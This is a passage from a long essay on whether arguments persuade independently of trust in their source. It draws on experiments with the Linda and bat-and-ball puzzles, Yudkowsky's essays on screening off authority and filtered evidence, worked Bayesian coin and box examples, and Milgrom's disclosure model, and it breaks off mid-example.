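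If an argument keeps its force whoever gives it, it should also survive being passed along by people the final listener has never met. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested this with the Linda puzzle and the well-known bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

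They first divided 226 students in Lyon into 12 large groups. Half of the groups could discuss the problems with their neighbours, and the other half could only look at their neighbours' answers. The right answers spread quickly through the groups that talked. Seeing other people's answers gave no advantage over working alone. In one group, 2 of 14 students had the right answer when the discussion began, and in another, 3 of 24 did. It still spread, although the most common confidence rating among those who were wrong was the maximum. In another group, nobody had the right answer at the start, and everyone was still wrong at the end.

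The researchers then passed written arguments about the Linda puzzle down a chain of 423 online participants, divided into eight generations. Each person answered the puzzle, read a correct argument from someone in the previous generation, and wrote their own. The researchers passed on arguments only from people who had started with the wrong answer and changed their minds. The last arguments in the chain were as convincing as the first. Some became longer and clearer along the way, whereas stories usually lose detail when people retell them.

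Claidière and colleagues explain this by saying that people rebuild the argument for themselves rather than repeating it from memory. To test this, they gave some people only a fragment of the argument, the remark that the statement would hold whether or not Linda was married. The fragment convinced 22% of those who had been wrong, while complete arguments convinced 50%. But 18 of the 26 people convinced by the fragment went on to write out the argument in full, about the same proportion as among people who had read a complete one. Those 18 could not have copied the missing parts from any speaker, whether trustworthy or not.

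Claidière and colleagues also tried to change people's answers without an argument. They told some participants that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes", and told others that only 5 had. No one in either group changed their answer. When the researchers added an argument for each side, 62% of those who had been wrong switched if "yes" was the majority answer and 47% if it was the minority one, a difference that could be due to chance.

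Authority was more powerful. When the experimenters announced that "yes" was correct, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, and when they also gave an argument, 78% did. Only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the announcement alone wrote a complete argument for the answer, compared with 25 of the 40 who accepted it after also reading an argument. The experimenters' authority had less effect secondhand. The researchers gave another 28 people who had been wrong a message, supposedly from a fellow participant, that the experimenters had said "yes" was right. Four of them switched, and none of the four could justify the answer.

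These figures also suggest that the source matters even for a demonstrative argument. About half of the people who started out wrong and read an argument from the experimenters ended up able to explain the answer. In the experiment with fragments, where the complete arguments came from anonymous participants, a third did. The comparison is loose because the two groups took part in different studies, but the difference is what you would expect if people read an argument more carefully when they respect its source.

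### Can arguments do without trust?

These experiments grew out of a theory about why people reason. According to Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), people evolved the ability mainly to exchange arguments. Someone making an argument wants to convince, so she looks for points on her own side and doesn't examine them very hard. Someone hearing an argument loses if she accepts a bad one or rejects a good one. Mercier therefore expects listeners to be demanding but objective, and to recognise a strong argument even when it comes from somebody untrustworthy. On this theory, both sides gain when a listener accepts a good argument from a speaker she doesn't trust.

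In one of Mercier's examples, Sarah plans to take subway line A, and Martin tells her to take line B. She may ignore him, but if he says that line A wasn't working that morning, she will probably change her plans. She hasn't seen the broken line, so she is still relying on Martin's testimony, which is now more specific and lets her make an inference for herself. The puzzle about Linda is different because its premises are stipulated, so Martin has nothing to report. Mercier accepts that a listener's trust in the source affects whether she believes a conclusion, even if she judges the argument fairly. He also says that discussion works only if the participants share some incentive, such as a wish to be right.

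Dutilh Novaes thinks that he is too optimistic. She borrows from social exchange theory, a branch of sociology that studies how people trade favours, goods and information when nobody has fixed the terms in advance. People in such exchanges choose partners, and they prefer partners they trust. She treats an argument as an exchange of this kind and divides it into three stages:

1. **Exposure.** The speaker has to reach the listener at all. Censorship may prevent this, or so many people may be talking that she never notices him.
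2. **Choosing whom to engage with.** The listener has limited time, so she decides which speakers are worth it. Trust matters here, although other things do too.
3. **Engagement with the content.** Only now does she try to understand the argument and judge whether it is any good.

A listener who distrusts a speaker may stop at the second stage, and then the quality of the argument makes no difference. Dutilh Novaes thinks this is often reasonable. If you suspect somebody is trying to mislead you, you may expect their arguments to be faulty, and you could spend the time on someone better. But when people believe most sources are unreliable, they stick to the few they know and lose whatever they might have learned from the rest. She thinks authoritarian politicians exploit this when they persuade their followers that journalists and scientists can't be trusted.

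Dutilh Novaes's main example is vaccination. Fear that vaccines cause autism has survived the retraction of the paper that encouraged it, and scientific arguments have done little to remove it. People seem more likely to accept vaccines if they trust the government, the health system or their own doctor. Mercier cites similar evidence that written messages in favour of flu vaccination have largely failed, while discussion with experts has increased support for it. He thinks conversation helps because the expert can answer objections, whereas Dutilh Novaes thinks a doctor succeeds because the patient already trusts the doctor. A talk with a doctor usually involves both, so this kind of evidence can't show which of them is right.

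The laboratory experiments can't settle the disagreement between Mercier and Dutilh Novaes, because they removed the first stage and part of the second. The researchers recruited people to read an argument, so participants didn't have to notice it among many others or decide that its author deserved a hearing. They still chose how much effort to put in, and the 2019 experiments found that distrust affected that choice. Mercier would therefore be right that his participants judged the argument itself objectively, and Dutilh Novaes would be right that distrust kept people from engaging with it.

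They also agree about the puzzle more than their general claims suggest. Dutilh Novaes accepts that group discussion clearly leads people towards the truth when a problem has one right answer within an agreed framework, as in logic and mathematics. She has doubts about other problems, and about whether ordinary listeners can judge if premises support a conclusion. The puzzle provides some evidence for these doubts too, since 101 of the 166 people who had given the tempting answer online kept it after reading a short, complete proof that it was wrong.

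### Beyond the puzzle

The reduction claim is false about the puzzle. Someone who has gone through both possibilities about Linda has a reason to answer yes beyond her own conviction, because the answer is yes in either case. She would have the same reason even if the person who showed her the two cases had no interest in the truth and perhaps wanted to win her confidence for something worse. His word alone would not have given her that reason.

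She could be wrong about having checked. In the online experiment, 35% of those who gave the tempting answer chose the highest point on the confidence scale, so feeling certain is a poor guide. The people who had really solved the puzzle were protected because they could go back to the cases. In the online experiments about Linda, 44 people explained the right answer correctly and then read an argument against it, and all 44 kept their answer.

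Several features of the puzzle make this possible, and most arguments lack at least one of them. Trouche and colleagues point to two conditions that Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986. The listeners must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who has found it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. In a study by Levin and Druyan, groups of schoolchildren discussed a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. They did worse after talking, because confident children with the wrong answer won the others over. The children had probably never met the idea of angular speed. Trouche and colleagues suspect that the best arguments a child of that age could understand may even have favoured the wrong answer.

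Experts can be in the same position. Some probability problems require people to combine a test result with how common a condition is. Stanovich and West found in 1999 that arguments for the standard answer to such problems were no more convincing than arguments against it. Specialists had long disagreed about the right answer. A listener who finds two opposing arguments about equally good can't use them to decide which speaker to believe, so what she knows about the speakers becomes useful again.

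Another difference is that the puzzle has few premises people can dispute, though it does have one. One group in Neuchâtel rejected the answer "yes" because, they said, widowers and people in civil unions might not be clearly married or unmarried. The researchers found the objection defensible and left the group out of the analysis. In an argument about vaccines or wind farms, nearly every premise is open to such objections, and the listener usually has to rely on someone else for the facts.

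Mercier and his co-authors hypothesize that people may also be able to judge arguments of this looser kind objectively. The Finnish survey experiment, in which the speaker's interests affected the ratings of political arguments, counts somewhat against this. Even if the hypothesis is correct, an objective listener can judge only what the speaker has given her, though for the puzzle that is all she needs.

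## The geologist and the delinquent: when an argument makes its author irrelevant

Most arguments, unlike the puzzle about Linda, require the listener to trust the speaker on some points, so she needs to know how much his reputation should count once she has heard the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, discusses this in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* on the website Read the Sequences.

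In his example, Arthur hears a counterintuitive statement about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and judges it 90% likely to be true. He then hears an equally counterintuitive one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, and judges it 10% likely. Neither speaker gives a reason, so Arthur has only their testimony to go on.

Arthur also hears two statements about physics. David backs his with a detailed explanation and references. Ernie's argument involves several leaps of faith, although he says it is the best he could give to anyone. Arthur assigns a 90% probability to David's statement and 10% to Ernie's.

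Yudkowsky then adds the missing information. Barry and Charles each make a full technical case, the cases are equally good, and Arthur confirms the references. David and Ernie have the same credentials; perhaps both are physicists, or both are clowns. Arthur should now find Barry's claim barely more probable than Charles's, but he should still find David's much more probable than Ernie's. Someone who fully knows an argument has little left to learn from the speaker's standing, but can still learn a lot from the argument after learning the speaker's standing first.

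### Why one fact can make another useless

If one fact would make you 90% sure of something and another would make you 9% sure, you cannot work out how sure to be after learning both until you know how the facts are connected. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it is on there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and it stays at 90% when you learn that it is also night, because the night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

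The sprinkler screens off the night, which means that once you know about the sprinkler, the night no longer changes the probability. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) takes the idea from Reichenbach and gives two conditions for it. The screened-off fact must be evidence on its own, and it must add nothing once you know the other fact. A detective dusts for fingerprints because they are evidence that a suspect was at the scene. If she already knows he was there when the crime took place, the prints do not help her decide whether he is guilty.

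Yudkowsky thinks that an expert's opinion is connected to the truth in a similar chain:

truth → goodness of the argument → expert's belief

The arrows show what influences what. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who examine those arguments come to believe the claims. No arrow runs straight from the truth to the expert's belief, so the expert has no way of detecting the truth except through the arguments. The equation that Yudkowsky reads off this graph follows in three steps:

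1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a claim is true, given a good argument and a believing expert, are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio for finding both.
2. The probability of finding both if the claim is true is P(good argument | true) × P(expert believes | good argument, true). The probability if it is false has the same form.
3. The expert responds only to the argument, so the probability that he believes the claim, given a good argument, is the same whether the claim is true or false. That number appears in both halves of the ratio, and it cancels.

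What remains is the earlier odds multiplied by P(good argument | true) / P(good argument | false). Those are also the odds for somebody who has never heard of the expert, and so:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a claim initially has a 50% probability of being true. A good argument for it exists with probability 80% if it is true and 10% if it is false. The expert believes the claim 90% of the time when there is a good argument and 20% of the time when there isn't. If Arthur knows only that the expert believes the claim, his probability should rise to about 74%. If he knows only that there is a good argument, it should rise to 89%, and it should stay there when he learns what the expert thinks, even if the expert rejects the claim. If he learns that there is no good argument, his probability should fall to 18%, whatever the expert thinks.

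With these figures, authority does not screen off argument, although one reader complained that the essay's words could be rearranged into an equally plausible case that it does. Someone who knows only the expert's opinion gives the claim a probability of 74%, and will move to 89% on learning that the argument is good or to 18% on learning that it is not. Argument screens off authority but not the reverse because the expert makes mistakes. If he believed a claim exactly when there was a good argument for it, Arthur would learn as much from his belief as from the argument, and each would screen off the other.

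### When authority still counts

The equation holds only if Arthur can follow the argument. If he can't, Yudkowsky writes, the technical terms are "just impressive noises", and how much Arthur believes them will depend on who says them. The argument must also contain everything the speaker relied on, including any authorities he listened to. This is why David and Ernie have to say they have given the best explanation they can.

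Yudkowsky admits that real arguments never quite meet these conditions. A good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a lesser authority considered does not make up for what he missed. Judging a step in an argument may also require intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it legitimate to trust a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more if it comes from E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than if it comes from himself. But he thinks a stronger argument easily outweighs this advantage. He once found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books "because algebra trumps authority".

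The geologist's experience gives his belief a second connection to the truth, separate from the argument he offers. Suppose his trained eye alone would be right 70% of the time. If he offers no argument, his opinion should raise Arthur's confidence from 50% to 70%. If a good argument has already made Arthur 89% confident, the geologist's trained eye raises that to 95%. This smaller gain fits Yudkowsky's view that authority counts for little, but not for nothing, once Arthur has a good argument.

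Some readers thought authority deserved more weight than this. One objected that speakers rarely give full technical arguments to people who can follow them, and that the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Another pointed out that "argument goodness" in the graph covers both the arguments that led the expert to his opinion and the argument he gives you. If these differ, knowing the one he gave you leaves a path open from the truth to his belief, so his opinion is still informative. One reader said there are so many relevant observations about climate change that a layman will do worse by trying to check the evidence than by trying to decide whom to trust.

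Someone defended the essay by saying that people give authority too much weight when they could partly judge the arguments themselves, and that even experts go along with the majority. This may be good advice, though another reader saw no general bias in either direction. But it doesn't fix the essay's graph, which is accurate only when the speaker has given his actual reasons.

### How good an argument is and how good it seems

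Another objection was that people are bad at judging whether they know enough to follow a technical argument. This objection bears most directly on the reduction claim, because the equation assumes Arthur knows the argument is good, while he can observe only that it seems good to him. How good it seems depends partly on how good it is and partly on the arguer's skill at making bad arguments look good.

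Let *s* be the probability that a bad argument from this arguer seems good to this listener, and assume for now that a good argument always does. As before, a good argument exists with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. A true claim will then seem well argued with probability 0.8 + 0.2*s*, because the remaining 20% of true claims have only bad arguments, which succeed with probability *s*. A false claim will seem well argued with probability 0.1 + 0.9*s*. The likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is therefore:

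(0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.1 + 0.9*s*)

The table shows what happens if the arguer makes the case for 100 true claims and 100 false ones. The numbers are illustrative, and other starting figures would change every row except the last.

| Arguer's skill, *s* | True claims that seem well argued | False claims that seem well argued | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a convincing claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
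| 0 | 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 19 | 4.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 55 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 |

Skill at making bad arguments look good helps false claims much more than true ones, because 90 of the 100 false claims rest on bad arguments but only 20 of the true ones do. Even an arguer who can pass off just one bad argument in ten nearly doubles the number of false claims that the listener finds convincing.

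The reduction claim is the case where *s* = 1. The argument leaves her at 50%, and any further confidence has to come from the arguer's decision to defend this claim. The lower *s* is, the better the replies to the reduction claim hold. At *s* = 0 the listener can tell exactly which arguments are good, and an argument has all the force that Yudkowsky gives it. A listener who knew that an argument was good would be at 89% even if its author were a master of deception, because its goodness screens off the author's skill just as it screens off the expert's opinion. She has to consider his skill because she knows only how good the argument seems.

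But if the argument fails to convince her, her probability falls to 18% however skilled the arguer is. A good argument always seems good in this model, so an unconvincing one must be bad. Great skill only makes the arguer less likely to fail.

Real listeners also reject good arguments, as most people did when they first read the explanation about Linda. If a good argument seems good with probability *g* instead of always, only the ratio of *s* to *g* matters. A listener who accepts 40% of good arguments and 4% of bad ones is at 0.81, the same as one who accepts all good arguments and 10% of bad ones. A listener who accepts 40% of both learns nothing from being convinced, even though she rejects most bad arguments. Being hard to persuade therefore protects a listener only if she rejects bad arguments more often than good ones. In the control experiment with the Linda puzzle, *s* was roughly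 a tenth of *g*.

### Whether being convinced replaces the argument

The calculation assumes that the listener's only evidence is that the argument seems good to her. Weatherson examines a general form of this assumption. Someone rationally judges, from some evidence, that a claim is true. Other people may reasonably treat her judgment as evidence for the claim, but if she adds it to the evidence that produced it, she seems to count the same thing twice. She can avoid this if either her judgment or the evidence screens off the other.

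Weatherson argues that the second view, which he calls Judgments Screen Evidence, is false. On this view, once we have used evidence to reach a judgment, we can ignore the evidence. The fingerprints make the view tempting, because the detective collects them to find out whether the suspect was at the scene and can ignore them once she knows.

Weatherson thinks this idea lies behind a comparison by the philosopher Roger White. One person takes a pill that gives her a belief, with an even chance that the belief is true. Another weighs some evidence about a claim, knowing that some rational people conclude from that evidence that the claim is true and others that it is false. White argues that the second person is no more likely to be right than the first. Weatherson replies that the second person is much better off, because she has reasons for her belief, can defend it against challenges and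 knows when she would give it up. If her judgment were her only evidence, she would have lost those reasons as soon as she made it.

At *s* = 1, a convincing argument resembles White's pill. Weatherson's reply is clearly right about someone who has worked through both possibilities for Linda. But a listener who has fallen for a bad argument also thinks she has reasons, and may defend them vigorously. Weatherson is discussing judgments that are in fact rational, and he doesn't assume that the person making one can tell that it is. Someone with a good argument does have more to go on than the fact that she finds it convincing, but she still needs some idea of *s* to estimate how likely her argument is to be good.

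### What makes a bad argument harder to pass off

The same arguer may have a high *s* with one listener and a low one with another, and a listener can often lower *s* by rereading the argument. Suppose that every bad argument contains one faulty step, and that the listener has a 50% chance of noticing it on each reading. If an argument convinces her after one reading, *s* is 0.5 and her probability rises to 62%. If it still convinces her after a second reading, *s* is 0.25 and her probability is 72%. If it still does after four, *s* is about 0.06 and her probability is 84%.

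Short steps help because faults in them are easier to notice. If the steps are so dense that the listener has only a 10% chance of noticing the fault on each reading, then even after four readings *s* is about 0.66, and her probability is 57%. An arguer with something to hide therefore has a motive to compress his reasoning, and a listener who suspects this can ask him to spell it out in smaller steps.

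The chance of noticing a fault also depends on the listener's skill. Schoolchildren who have never learned about angular speed have almost no chance of finding a mistake that depends on it, so *s* stays close to 1 however long they look. Even for a competent listener, extra time helps less than these figures suggest, because somebody who overlooked a fault once will probably overlook it again for the same reason. A second reader with different training may help more than a third reading by the same person.

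The first row of the table still contains 10 false claims. The arguments for them pass every test the listener can apply, and in some cases the speaker will have left out a fact that would have reversed the conclusion.

### Two experiments on source and content

The calculation is about how people ought to reason. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) compares a similar theory with how people do reason. In its model, what a speaker reports depends on both whether the claim is true and whether the speaker is reliable. The model multiplies these two influences into a single likelihood ratio, so the strength of the reported evidence matters less when the speaker is less reliable.

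There is therefore a limit to how much a doubtful source can change a listener's mind. Suppose that a reliable source would report a favourable result 99% of the time if a drug works and 1% of the time if it doesn't. If a listener is 50% confident that the drug works, a favourable report from a source she fully trusts raises her confidence to 99%. If she thinks there is only a 60% chance that the source is reliable, and that otherwise it reports either result at random, her confidence rises to only 79%. Even if a reliable source's reports were always correct, it would rise to only 80%.

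In the first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues on four subjects, including the safety of a drug and the release date of a games console. In the drug dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that the drug is safe because he has read that it caused no side effects in one experiment or in fifty, depending on the version. His source is either the journal *Science* or a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Jimmy should be. Both the better source and the larger number of experiments raised the ratings, and the source made more difference. Fifty experiments reported in *Science* scored higher than the sum of the two separate effects would predict.

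The other experiment measured changes in people's own beliefs. In it, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated whether an energy drink called FIZZ would increase their energy, first after reading its slogan and again after reading an argument from either an independent consumer watchdog or a circular email. The strong argument included figures, such as a 6% improvement in athletes' speed over 200 metres from a new ingredient. A weaker one relied on praise from a football team and a tennis player, and a very weak one on the drink's bubbles and its name. Source and content interacted again. The weaker argument changed beliefs significantly more when it came from the watchdog than when it came from the email, but the source made no significant difference with the strong argument or the very weak one.

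Unlike Arthur in Yudkowsky's essay, these students couldn't look anything up, so the result doesn't show that a strong argument made its source irrelevant. They had to take the 6% on trust, just like the tennis player's praise, and a spammer can invent a laboratory as easily as an athlete. They may have mistaken detail for argument, or the groups, with only 20 students each, may have been too small to show a real difference. Hahn and colleagues point out that the result is compatible with their theory. An interaction on a rating scale shows that people don't simply add source and content, but it is weaker evidence that they multiply them, since many other rules would also produce an interaction.

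### What a message reveals about its source

What a speaker says also affects how reliable he seems. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, you roll two dice, and knowing the first doesn't help you predict the second until somebody announces the total. If the total is 7 and the first die shows 6, the second must show 1. Similarly, the truth of a claim may have nothing to do with a speaker's reliability until he makes the claim. After that, the less likely the claim is, the less likely he is to be reliable.

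Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested this with bare assertions. A clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommends either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a cough. In one experiment, 131 people rated the speaker's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after learning the recommendation. Ratings rose by about half a point when the claim was expected and fell by 1.1 when it was unexpected. A replication with 79 people found the same rise, but the fall was only 0.2 and may have been due to chance.

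Other participants rated the claims instead. Hearing a claim from a reliable speaker raised its rating by 1.8 points, and hearing it from an unreliable one lowered it by 0.7. In a replication, the figures were 2.2 and 1.7. So people took an unreliable speaker's word as evidence against the claim rather than just ignoring it, which makes sense only if such a speaker is more likely to recommend a remedy that doesn't work than one that does. Most of us would consider a drug addict's views on coughs uninformative rather than usually wrong. The participants may therefore have come close to the genetic fallacy, although the question "How convincing is the claim?" may also have led some of them to rate the speaker's performance.

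A final experiment, with 416 people, made no mention of reliability. One group read that a speaker had said something expected, and another read that the speaker had said something unexpected. Both then rated a neutral claim from the same speaker, and the first group rated it 0.64 points higher. A third group saw only the neutral claim, but comparisons with it did not clearly show whether expected claims had raised trust or unexpected ones had lowered it. Collins and colleagues think this habit could drive groups apart, because each side judges the other less reliable merely for saying surprising things, and then discounts whatever it says next.

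They also distinguish two ways in which a source can matter. Sometimes its endorsement is the evidence, as when an authority says that something is so. Sometimes it passes on evidence that it might have garbled, like a laboratory that occasionally mixes up patients' samples. Their own experiments concerned endorsement, and the earlier ones on FIZZ and the drug concerned transmission. When Arthur looks up Charles's references, he no longer has to worry about transmission, and if he can follow the whole case he no longer needs the endorsement. Collins and colleagues accept that the source is not obviously relevant when a listener can check all the facts, but they think most real arguments fall somewhere between that and complete dependence on the source.

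Hahn and colleagues mention that a thorough, well-structured argument from a new acquaintance makes him look more like an expert. The calculation with *s* suggests that it could also make him look more like a master arguer. Suppose a listener thinks he is equally likely to be an ordinary arguer, whose *s* is 0.1, or a master, whose *s* is 1, and he makes a convincing case. Her probability that he is a master should rise from 50% to about 66%, because a master always produces a convincing case and an ordinary arguer does so only about half the time. Her probability for the claim should rise from 50% to about 60%, compared with 81% if she knew he was an ordinary arguer.

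## The hired advocate: true considerations chosen by an interested party

Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Buyers can't open them, but some outward signs help, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The owners bid to hire a clever advocate, and the owner of box B wins. The advocate then tells the buyers about the blue stamp on box B and every other sign in its favour. He never lies, but he leaves out every sign that favours box A.

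The advocate in Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences) is a hard case for the reply that arguments bring up considerations listeners can weigh for themselves. A buyer can weigh the blue stamp, and it really is evidence. But if she took every true sign at face value, an advocate with enough signs to pick from could lead her to believe that either box held the diamond. Knowing that he is arguing for box B doesn't help her either, because if the owners know nothing about the boxes, his choice of side shows only which of them bid more to hire him.

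The advocate's motives matter when the buyer has only the signs he selected. If she can examine both boxes, she can list all the signs herself, and his motives become irrelevant to her judgment.

### What three heads are worth

Yudkowsky simplifies the problem with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with the two possibilities equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and tells you that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. He gives no figures, but they are easy to work out.

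Suppose the speaker decided before the first flip to report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they showed. A coin that favours heads is twice as likely to produce each head as a coin that favours tails. The likelihood ratio for three heads is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

Now suppose he wants you to think the coin favours heads, so he picks three heads at random and names them whenever there are at least three. All you learn is that there were at least three. The chance of fewer than three is:

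- (1 + 10 × 2 + 45 × 4) / 3¹⁰ = 201 / 59,049, or 0.3%, if the coin favours heads
- (1,024 + 10 × 512 + 45 × 256) / 3¹⁰ = 17,664 / 59,049, or 29.9%, if it favours tails

The terms in each sum are for no heads, one head and two heads. The speaker can therefore name three heads 99.7% of the time with one coin and 70.1% of the time with the other. The ratio is 1.42, so the probability is 1.42 / 2.42, or 59%.

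Finally, suppose he names every head. The other seven flips must then have been tails, and each tail halves the odds. The ratio is 2³ / 2⁷ = 1/16, and the probability is 1/17, or about 6%.

Three heads are worth a factor of 8 under all these rules, but the rules differ in what you can infer about the other seven flips. If the speaker picked the flips in advance, you can infer nothing about the others. If he named every head, the others are all tails, worth a factor of 1/128, so the combined factor is 8/128, or 1/16. If he picked three heads from however many there were, the factor for the others is about 0.18, because the more heads he had, the less likely he was to pick these three. So a true consideration keeps its weight when an interested party offers it, but the listener also has to weigh what that party left out.

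Yudkowsky's other example is the Monty Hall problem. Money is behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If he always opens an empty door that you didn't pick, you should switch, because the money is behind door 3 two times out of three. If he always opens door 2 regardless, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If he opens a door only when your first choice was right, you should keep door 1. You see the same empty door in all three versions, but the right choice depends on how the host decides what to open.

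### When true evidence for a claim counts against it

An advocate usually keeps talking until he runs out of material. Yudkowsky told one reader that a listener's probability should then rise with each point the advocate makes and fall sharply when he says "therefore", because she now knows he has nothing more. To put figures on this with the coin, suppose the advocate for heads names the heads one at a time, in random order, and will name them all unless interrupted.

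| Heads named | Probability that the coin favours heads, if someone interrupts him | Probability if he has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 6% |
| 4 | 69% | 20% |
| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 6 | 91% | 80% |
| 7 | 97% | 94% |

The advocate has to name six heads before his finished case helps his side. If he stops at four, he lowers the probability from 50% to 20%, even though all the evidence he gave was true and in his favour.

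The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2012), in *Biased information as anti-information*, applies the same reasoning to ordinary debate. Gwern argues that the backfire effect, the reported tendency of people to hold a belief more firmly after meeting an argument against it, can be reasonable, though psychologists usually treat it as irrational. If you expect an opponent to lead with his best argument, you can infer from a mediocre one that he has nothing better, and so become more confident in your belief.

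In an online conversation that Gwern reproduces, one participant worked out an example. The quality scores of arguments for a claim average 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An advocate has ten arguments and presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. All four are better than the average argument for a true claim, but their likelihood ratio is 0.40, which lowers a probability of 50% to 28%. If he had only six arguments to choose from, the same four would have a ratio of 1.29 and raise the probability from 50% to 56%.

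The difference comes from the arguments he held back. On their own, the four he presented have a ratio of about 2.3. But each one he held back must score below 1.07, which happens 54% of the time if the claim is true and 73% of the time if it is false, so each multiplies the ratio by about 0.74. Two held-back arguments lower the ratio to 1.29, and six lower it to 0.40. The same four considerations, equally true and equally easy to weigh, therefore support the claim if the advocate had few arguments to choose from but count against it if he had many.

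It is uncertain whether people actually reason this way. Gwern labels the piece as notes and gives his confidence in it as "unlikely". The best-known evidence for the backfire effect came from a 2010 paper by Nyhan and Reifler, whose samples he considers small. He also cites a 2017 study in which Haglin repeated their later experiment on flu vaccines and did not find the effect. The calculation can still be right about how a listener should respond, but only if the advocate has made the best case for his side. He may be lazy or not know the best arguments. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that the owner of box A could also pay somebody to argue weakly for box B.

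### Signs that are hard to find on an empty box

A case from an interested party can also be very strong. dkl9 argued that a clever arguer gives weak evidence rather than none, and a commenter offered an example. If somebody determined to convict Bob of murder names ten witnesses and says that several security cameras recorded the killing, that is powerful evidence, provided you talk to the witnesses and get the footage. If the worst he can find is that Bob once got into a fight in middle school, that is a reason to think Bob less likely to be guilty than you did before.

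The footage would be hard to obtain if Bob were innocent, however long the prosecutor searched. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain sign appears on half of the boxes with diamonds and on one empty box in a thousand. If the advocate could have looked only for this sign, he would be 500 times as likely to find it on a box with a diamond as on an empty one. If he could have looked for 100 different signs of this strength and reported any he found, he would find at least one on practically every box with a diamond and on 9.5% of empty boxes. The ratio falls to about 10.5, which is still enough to raise the probability of a diamond from 50% to 91%.

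But if he could have looked for 5,000 such signs, he would find at least one on 99% of empty boxes, and telling you about it would give you almost no evidence. How much force a consideration keeps after selection therefore depends on how rare it would be if the conclusion were false, compared with how many places the advocate could look. An advocate who could find a striking truth to support any conclusion would satisfy the reduction claim without a false premise or faulty step.

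### The newcomer and the veteran

Read the Sequences also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. If an argument against your view annoys you, you probably know the subject well enough to have taken a side, and you already know your own side's best points. Hearing the other side's case therefore gives you no reason to suppose that there are further facts in your favour that you haven't heard, and the unwelcome argument, like the blue stamp, is still evidence.

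Suppose you saw some of the coin's ten flips yourself, and the advocate for heads will name a head among the flips you missed, if there is one. If you saw none of the flips, his report multiplies the odds by only 1.02, because almost any coin would have given him a head to report. If you saw six, it multiplies them by 1.23, and if you saw eight, by 1.6. If you saw nine, it doubles them, which is the full value of a head, because he had only one flip to report on.

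So two people can hear the same true remark from the same hired advocate, and one should change her mind much more than the other. If someone has followed the debate over wind farms for years and an executive tells her a fact she had missed, she should give it nearly full weight. A listener who had never thought about wind farms before the executive began talking should hear from an opponent before drawing a conclusion.

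But the veteran's position is less secure than it looks. She may have learned her own side's case from its advocates, who also selected their facts. If she has heard mostly about the tails because an advocate for tails chose what to tell her, her starting point needs the same correction as the remark she has just heard. She may also be wrong about how much of the subject she has seen. Someone who thinks she has seen nine of the ten flips, when there were really a hundred, will give far too much weight to the next head.

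A newcomer can learn something from a one-sided case if the case is weak enough. Yudkowsky suggests that people can't really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes, after which they know the theory is solid.

### Two advocates

Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing both sides. In theory, the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each fact, so the court will see them all. Read the Sequences rates two clever arguers as almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two boxes, but many real questions have more than two sides.

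The arrangement also depends on letting both advocates finish. If one names every head and the other names every tail, you know all ten flips, and it no longer matters that both were biased. If the court allows each of them only three flips, and both manage to name three, you learn that there were between three and seven heads. That is equally likely with either coin, so your estimate stays at 50%. You learn something about which coin it is only if one of them can't name three. If the advocate for tails can name only two, there were eight heads, and the odds are 64 to 1 that the coin favours heads.

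### How a suspicious buyer gets the whole truth

Economists have asked when a listener can do without the second advocate. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about his product. He can conceal any of them or be as vague as he likes, but he cannot say anything false, perhaps because the buyer can check his claims or because the law punishes false advertising. The salesman wants to sell as much as possible, and the buyer buys more the better she thinks the product is.

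For a concrete version, imagine that every used-car dealer has an inspection report grading his car from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common, and that buyers pay according to the grade they expect. The following happens if a dealer can keep the report to himself:

1. If buyers assume that a car without a report is average, grade 3, dealers with a 4 or a 5 will show their reports.
2. Only cars graded 1 to 3 now lack a report. Their average is 2, so dealers with a 3 are better off showing theirs.
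3. The cars that remain average 1.5, so dealers with a 2 show their reports as well.
4. A buyer who sees no report can now conclude that the car is a 1.

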